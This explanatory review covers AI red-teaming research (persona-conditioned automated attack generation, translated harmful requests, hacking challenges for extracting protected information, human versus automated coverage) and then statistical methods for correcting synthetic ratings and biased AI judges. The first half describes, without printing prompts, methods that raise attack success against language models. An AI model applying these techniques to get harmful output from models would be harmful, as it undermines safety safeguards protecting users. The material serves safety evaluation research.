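*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that varies prompts by type of risk and style of attack. "Expert" personas, such as a political strategist, included professional skills and motives, while "ordinary user" personas, such as a yoga instructor, included details like age, religion and wealth. The researchers either used one persona throughout or had a model invent new ones to suit each prompt. Each version produced 2,000 prompts, starting from examples in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers.

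*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six models from three families. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded and a diversity score, which is higher when prompts share fewer words. For tests with two fixed personas, it gives both results.

| Personas | Success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Diversity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
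| None | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Fixed experts | 0.18, 0.28 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.55, 0.58 |
| Fixed ordinary users | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.60, 0.54 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Generated expert personas raised the success rate against GPT-4o to 0.23, with a diversity score of 0.62. The 2025 paper reports this as an 89% improvement, although the rates in its table imply that success roughly doubled. Across six models, the improvement was 46%. Generated ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts but succeeded less often than generated experts. Across the six models, fixed ordinary-user personas did slightly worse than no persona. The researchers suggest that everyday details add variety, while explicit motives make prompts more effective.

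Neither test compared the personas' prompts with those of real people from the same backgrounds, and the 2025 paper states that the method isn't designed to imitate such people. As with persona-conditioned raters, more variation doesn't show that the prompts vary as real people's would. GPT-4o also judged every answer, so an attack would not have counted as a success if GPT-4o failed to recognise the harm in the answer.

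### What practitioners gained and missed

In the 2026 study, 11 industry practitioners also tried an interactive version of the tool. They first rewrote prompts by hand, then used a fixed menu of risks and styles, and finally wrote personas for the tool to use.

All the participants said that the tool produced ideas they would not have had, even though they had written the personas themselves. Several used its suggestions to brainstorm and didn't follow them closely. Some held back when writing as "I", and writing about a fictional person made it easier to explore sensitive subjects.

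The prompts lacked an insider's knowledge. One participant said most of them sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Others wanted the tool to draw on real incidents and to infer what a given person would want, such as a journalist wanting to expose wrongdoing. Participants broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human red-teamers, though two saw it as a cheap alternative when none were available.

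People who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). These correlations are only suggestive because the study had just 11 people, and each extra edit also gave them another chance to succeed. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so practice may explain some of the gain from the last one.

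### Varied wording and varied harms

The diversity score in both studies is 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU measures how many of a prompt's words also appear in the other prompts. This score can be higher for prompts that test for fewer failures. Ten prompts that ask for the same dangerous instructions without sharing a single word score 1, although they test for one harm. If ten prompts each ask an image model to "draw a family celebrating" a different festival, they score only 0.2 because four of their five words are the same, but they could expose ten different failures. For example, Rastogi and colleagues found an image model that drew the festival of Holi when asked for Diwali.

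A diversity measure that compares meanings instead of words can still fail to show how many kinds of harm an attacker finds. Tava's measure, for example, compares prompts only within the same harmful behaviour.

Another approach is to sort confirmed failures by their consequences. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six preset threat categories a red team triggered. *ASPIRE* (2026) also measures how evenly failures are spread, using entropy among other measures. If p_k is the share of failures in category k, and there are K categories, the entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1 is

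H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k / ln K.

If 100 failures fall into four categories as 97, 1, 1 and 1, counting the categories found gives full coverage, but the normalized entropy is 0.12, compared with 1 for an even split. Both measures depend on the list of categories, so neither counts a harm that the list leaves out.

People write the list of harms that an automated red team looks for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 human red-teaming exercises and 190 automated ones, and concluded that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. The paper then tested one automated attacker with 45 versions of real instructions, keeping the rest of the method fixed. Instructions with examples of harm led to more successful attacks, while explicit definitions of harm led to fewer.

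*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) distinguishes searching a list of harms efficiently from adding to it. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, illustrate the difference. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A later study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones, a disparity that more tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed.

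In a small experiment, Gaikwad gave an open model 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into five other languages. None of the English requests drew an unsafe answer, but 35 of the 375 translated ones did. Another model labelled the answers and no native speaker checked them, so the exact rate is uncertain. Since both translation and labelling were automated, the result suggests that automation can find failures in a neglected language once a person thinks to include it.

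### Direct comparisons are few

Few studies compare the kinds of harm that people and programs find in the same system. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compare success rates instead. They work for a security company whose website hosts hacking challenges, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. Users who automated some or all of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Users chose their own methods, so the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate. Everyone attempting a challenge also had the same goal, so the result is weak evidence of who would discover a new kind of failure.

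*From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering this question. The researchers started with 1,000 crowdsourced prompts that had produced unsafe pictures from image models. Language models then wrote new prompts based on those examples, on strategies the researchers had identified in the crowd's work, or on both. Three automatic detectors checked the resulting pictures.

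| Source of prompts | Places named | Flagged by nudity detector | Flagged by filter for sexual content | Flagged by general harm detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58 | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| Models, given human examples | 186 | 40% | 3% | 17% |
| Models, given human strategies | 130 | 51% | 2% | 12% |
| Models, given both | 535 | 31% | 36% | 12% |

The models named many more places than people did, but the general detector, which also checks for violence and hate, flagged no more of their pictures than of people's. The comparison of pictures favours people, because they had already submitted theirs as failures. The set based on both examples and strategies was about 28 times as large as the human one, so it had more chances to include new places. Naming a town doesn't require knowing what would offend people there, and Quaye and colleagues warn that some of the prompts may rely on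 stereotypes. Every automated version also began with human examples or strategies, so the study can't show what models would have found without them.

### Failures that local people report

Rastogi and colleagues recruited 524 people through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, and collected 26,139 failures of image models. Participants could choose a standard category of harm or describe the problem themselves. Their descriptions included:

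- Pictures of bad omens, such as a monitor lizard inside a house.
- Breaches of religious rules, such as people wearing sandals in a temple.
- Breaches of local law or custom, such as a national flag used as a blanket.
- Missing cultural knowledge. Asked for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people, one model drew a White man operating on a sheep.

The last failure involves a word with another meaning in English, and a program might have found it by chance. But a judge would need to know who the Ewe are to recognise the mistake. The researchers report that participants' judgments often differed from those of existing image-safety classifiers.

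Only 83 of the study's roughly 20,500 distinct prompts also appeared in the earlier online crowd's collection, but different prompts can expose the same failure, so the harms may overlap more than the prompts do. The crowd mentioned specific cultures in 74% of its prompts and the local participants in 58%, but many of the crowd's references were to art, while the local participants referred more to food, ritual, places and law. A large part of the crowd's distinctive material came from one person, which shows that a few people can dominate an open exercise.

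The local participants were all students, and the training was in English, so they too were a limited sample of their regions. The right response to some of their reports is also unclear, because a picture that seems ominous in one place may be harmless elsewhere. A developer might need to vary the model's response by region instead of refusing everyone.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run a similar exercise on language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, red-teamers from nine Asian countries first agreed on the three most important kinds of bias in each country, then tested four models in English and regional languages. Campaign Asia reports that 86.1% of the biased answers took only one prompt to produce, so the difficulty was often more in knowing what to ask and recognising the bias than in getting past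 a model's defences. IMDA's 2026 exercise tested for leaks of private data and again found greater weaknesses in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*.

Like Rastogi and colleagues' study, these exercises show what local people can find. None of them gave an automated red team the same task, so they don't show whether it would have missed those failures.

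### Estimating what both miss

If people and programs tested the same model, the overlap between their findings could suggest how many failures neither had found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used it to count software faults. If people find n₁ types of failure, programs find n₂, and both find n₁₂ of them, the estimated total is

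N = n₁ · n₂ / n₁₂.

Suppose people find 60 types of failure, programs find 80, and 40 of these are found by both. Programs found two-thirds of the types that people found. If they also found two-thirds of all the types that exist, the total would be 120. Together they found 60 + 80 − 40 = 100, so both would have missed about 20.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. It is too low if people and programs tend to find the same failures. Suppose another 80 failures appear only in a language that neither group used. The estimate would still be 120 because the counts would not change, but the true total would be 200, with 100 unseen. If people and programs tend to find different failures, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

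The result also depends on what counts as one type of failure. If each distinct prompt in Rastogi and colleagues' collection and the earlier crowd's counted as a separate type, the estimate would be about 590,000 types, because only 83 prompts match. That figure reflects how many ways people can word a request and is almost useless for estimating the number of harms. For a useful estimate, people who know the relevant cultures would need to sort both sets of findings into the same categories, without knowing which came from a program.

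A developer with only an automated red team can make a similar estimate from how often it finds each failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this method to a different problem, using the formula

N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)),

where S is the number of types found so far, f₁ the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. If a program has found 80 types, 20 of them once and 9 of them twice, the formula gives 99. But the estimate covers only what more searching of the same kind could find, so it can't tell the developer how many failures are visible only to people.

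## How can a small human sample be combined with synthetic data?

Capture–recapture uses the failures that people find to estimate how many a program has missed. A small human sample can also correct a large set of synthetic ratings or survey answers. A developer has a model predict the answers of a large group, asks a random sample of that group for their real answers, and uses the difference between the sample's predicted and real answers to correct the model's average. The synthetic answers supplement the human ones instead of replacing them, and a formula gives the number of extra human respondents they are worth.

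### Why more synthetic answers don't remove a bias

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a question whose true average answer is 0.4, while a model's simulated respondents average 0.6. With only a few simulated answers, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide enough to include 0.4. With 10,000, it runs from 0.59 to 0.61 and excludes 0.4. The simulated answers would look the same if the true average were 0.6, so no number of them can reveal the error.

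Checking the model on earlier questions helps, but Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that agreement with people in one study can't rule out a consistent bias in the next. They cite work by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also, depending on the model, produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Hullman and colleagues accept unadjusted simulations for exploring ideas, but want a statistical correction based on human data before anyone draws firm conclusions.

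### Prediction-powered inference

The standard correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted from a method that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. For an average, it is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ [ f(X_i) − Y_i ].

The first term is the model's average prediction for N cases without human answers. The second is the model's average error on n cases where a person also gave an answer, Y_i. Suppose 10,000 predictions average 0.60. For 200 people who also answered, the predictions average 0.61 and the real answers 0.42. The predictions for those people are 0.19 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.19 = 0.41.

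The variance of this estimate is

σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N,

compared with σ²(Y)/n for the human answers alone. More synthetic answers shrink only the second term. The first depends on how much the model's error varies from case to case. A model that is always exactly 0.2 too high does no harm, because the correction removes a constant error completely. A model whose predictions vary but have nothing to do with people's answers makes the estimate less precise than if the developer had ignored it.

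To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the predictions a weight, λ:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ · ( f̄_N − f̄_n ).

Ȳ is the average human answer, and f̄_N and f̄_n are the average predictions for the large set and for the human sample. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. If the human sample is random, the two average predictions differ only by chance, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. If the predictions suggest that the people in the sample happen to be more favourable than usual, the formula lowers the estimate to adjust for this.

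### What the synthetic answers are worth

With unlimited synthetic answers, the variance becomes

[ σ²(Y) − 2λ·Cov(f, Y) + λ²·σ²(f) ] / n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(f, Y)/σ²(f), where it equals σ²(Y)·(1 − R²)/n. R² is the squared correlation between predictions and answers, or the share of the variation between individuals that the predictions explain. The n human answers are then worth as much as

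n_eff = n / (1 − R²)

human answers without a model. The table applies this to R² values from Ahn and colleagues.

| Source of predictions | R² | What 1,000 human answers are worth | Reduction in margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 digital twins in new studies | 4.4% | 1,046 | 2% |
| Regression on the same background records | 9.0% | 1,099 | 5% |
| GPT-3 in an election survey | 10.8% | 1,121 | 6% |
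| Perfect prediction of everything stable | 61.2% | 2,577 | 38% |

With the digital twins, a developer could recruit 1,000 people instead of 1,046. Even perfect knowledge of everyone's stable opinions would multiply the effective sample size by only about 2.6, because the rest of the variation in answers is noise. That limit comes from the survey that people answered twice, so it may differ for other surveys. The regression did better than the digital twins because Ahn and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions. A developer who is already collecting human answers could do the same, using some people's answers to train the regression and other people's for the correction.

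Simulations are best at predicting averages, but with this formula, only their ability to predict how individuals' answers differ makes the estimate more precise. A developer needs human answers to know whether the model's average is right, and once they have those answers, the correction replaces the model's average with the human one.

R² can be much higher for an average over many different items. For example, a developer may want to know how people would rate an assistant's answers overall. Suppose half the variation in ratings comes from differences between answers and half from differences between raters. A model that perfectly predicts each answer's average rating but cannot predict differences between raters has an R² of 50% for the overall average, which doubles the effective size of the human sample. For the average rating of a single answer, the same model has an R² of zero and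 adds nothing to the human sample.

With a limited number of items, the gain is smaller. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses the formula

n_eff = n / [ 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) ],

where N now counts all the items, including those with human labels, and ρ² plays the role of R². If people label 100 of 1,000 items and ρ² is 0.4, the human labels are worth 156. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends an AI judge only when ρ² is at least 0.4, and finds no dependable gain below 0.2.

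### How many respondents a model is worth by itself

Huang and colleagues consider a model that answers a new question without human help. Using similar questions that people have already answered, they find the largest number of simulated answers for which a confidence interval built from those answers still contains the human average on nearly all the questions. After an adjustment for the width of the intervals, this number measures how many human respondents the model can replace.

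GPT-4o's answers to questions about Americans' opinions were about as informative as those of 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested, all of which are now old. On middle-school mathematics questions, no model's answers were as informative as those of much more than 20 pupils. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. A sample of that size may be enough to choose which questions to study, but not to detect a small difference between two assistants. The estimate of 58 also applies only to new questions that resemble the ones tested.

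### Comparing systems with an AI judge

Developers often check that an AI judge agrees with people on a few items, then use its uncorrected scores to compare systems. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference and a biased judge. With rating scales, the uncorrected scores produced false differences most often when agreement with people was around 0.80–0.90, which researchers commonly call "almost perfect". With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

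One likely reason is that a small, consistent bias stands out when the judge makes little random error. For example, if the judge slightly favours long answers, an assistant that writes longer answers will reliably seem better. Prediction-powered versions of the same tests kept the rate of false differences close to 5%. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores however good the agreement looks.

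### What the correction requires

The human labels must come from a random sample of the items or people in question. Developers must also finish adjusting the judge's prompt before they look at those labels. If they rewrite the prompt until the judge's answers match the labels, the measured error will be too small, and so will the correction.

Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. The method should work properly with that many labels, but its estimates will be imprecise. With 30 yes-or-no labels and a ρ² of 0.4, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the human labels alone.

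A single correction for the whole population can leave every group's estimate wrong. Suppose a model overstates support for an answer by 5 points among 80% of people and understates it by 20 points among the rest. The errors cancel, so the overall correction is zero and neither group's estimate improves. Correcting each group separately requires human answers from each group. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so developers need to deliberately recruit people from small groups.

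### Correcting the labels used in training

A similar correction works on training data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* points out that adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled dataset generally doesn't remove the bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but AI annotators choose it only 20% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from people, the shorter answer wins 28% of comparisons, so training still favours the longer one.

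The paper instead corrects the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the human-labelled pairs using AI labels − loss on the same pairs using human labels).

Its method, DDPO, applies this to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In one test, a small model learned to write positive film reviews. The researchers reversed 40% of the preference labels at random to imitate AI errors, then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs.

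| Training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Mixed labels, no correction | 83.9% |
| Mixed labels, with correction | 93.3% |
| All original labels | 96.1% |

The correction recovered most of the loss, but the test was easier than correcting a real AI annotator. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels, and a sentiment classifier scored the reviews. The simulated errors were random, like AlpacaFarm's flips, rather than a consistent bias against brief answers. *DeDPO* (2026), which applies a related correction to image models, reports matching or exceeding the results of training on fully human-labelled data.

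Even a perfect correction of this kind restores only the pooled human preference, which can still override the preferences of a persistent minority. Practice partners and simulated users have no single average to correct, so developers can instead use a small human sample to change which ones they generate. Liang and colleagues did this in GAMMA with a few dozen human games.

### Choosing which items people label

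A small budget can be spent on having people label the items that the AI is most likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) looks for these items with a reward model trained on AI labels, picking out pairs where the AI's label fits the reward model badly. It automatically reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the general pattern and starts human annotation with the less extreme cases. This saves human effort but also makes the labels more uniform. If the AI had correctly labelled an unusual pair, such as one where people preferred a curt reply, the reversal would remove that exception from the data.

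*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels to guide language models as they judge new pairs of answers. For each new pair, the system finds similar pairs that people have already labelled, shows them to several models as examples, and combines the models' judgments. After each round, the developers check the results against a separate set of human labels.

AI ratings can also indicate how many people to ask, because they can help predict how much people will agree. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 Americans rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts from the PRISM dataset. About nine people rated each answer as text, and about nine others rated it as speech. GPT-4o rated the same answers ten times. The larger the gap between its ratings of the two answers, the more people tended to agree with one another (a correlation of 0.38 for text and 0.23 for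 speech). Models from two other companies showed the same pattern.

One person's choice matched the whole panel's 76–78% of the time where the AI's ratings were furthest apart, but only 49–52% of the time, about chance, where they were closest. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters when the gap between the AI's ratings exceeds 23 points out of 100 for text, or 9 for speech, and three otherwise. Using two raters instead of three cuts the cost of wide-gap prompts by a third, so if half of all prompts qualified, the total cost would fall by a sixth.

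The rule is better suited to finding a likely winner than to measuring disagreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the text ratings was 0.24 with one rater and 0.74 with about nine. Close AI ratings may also mean that two answers are equally good rather than that people have opposing tastes. The researchers removed offensive and distressing material, so the pattern may not hold for disputed safety judgments, where a model could be confident about an answer that divides people.

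Sending people only the difficult items also breaks the random sampling that prediction-powered inference needs. Developers can keep a separate random sample for the correction, or select items with known probabilities and weight each label by the inverse of its item's probability. If people label half the difficult prompts and 5% of the easy ones, each difficult label should count twice and each easy one 20 times. Every prompt needs some chance of selection, even if the AI seems certain about it.

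### A check before relying on synthetic data

A developer can combine these methods in five steps:

1. List the groups of people that matter and recruit a random sample from each. Keep all their answers out of the prompts, the fine-tuning data and the choice of personas. Holding back only some of a person's answers isn't enough, because the others may reveal that person's tastes.
2. Split each group into two halves and generate a synthetic sample the size of one half. Compare the first half with both the second half and the synthetic sample. With 100 people in each half, two human estimates of an evenly split opinion typically differ by about 7 points through chance alone, so a synthetic error of that size is no sign of a fault.
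3. Test averages, spread, links between answers and coverage separately. If the synthetic people represent particular individuals, compare departures from the average too, then shuffle the predictions between people as a control. When Ahn and colleagues did this with the digital twins, R² fell from 4.4% to less than 0.04%, so the small amount of information the twins contained was specific to the people they imitated.
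4. Calculate R² for each quantity of interest and use it to decide how many human answers to collect. Correct each group's estimate with that group's own answers.
5. Train one system on the human data alone and another on the human and synthetic data together, keeping everything else the same. Then have new people from each group compare the two. Reliably detecting a drop in one group's win rate from 50% to 40% takes about 200 independent comparisons, so five groups would need about 1,000. If the combined system does worse with one group, the developer needs more data from that group's members, because generating more of the same synthetic data would repeat the error.
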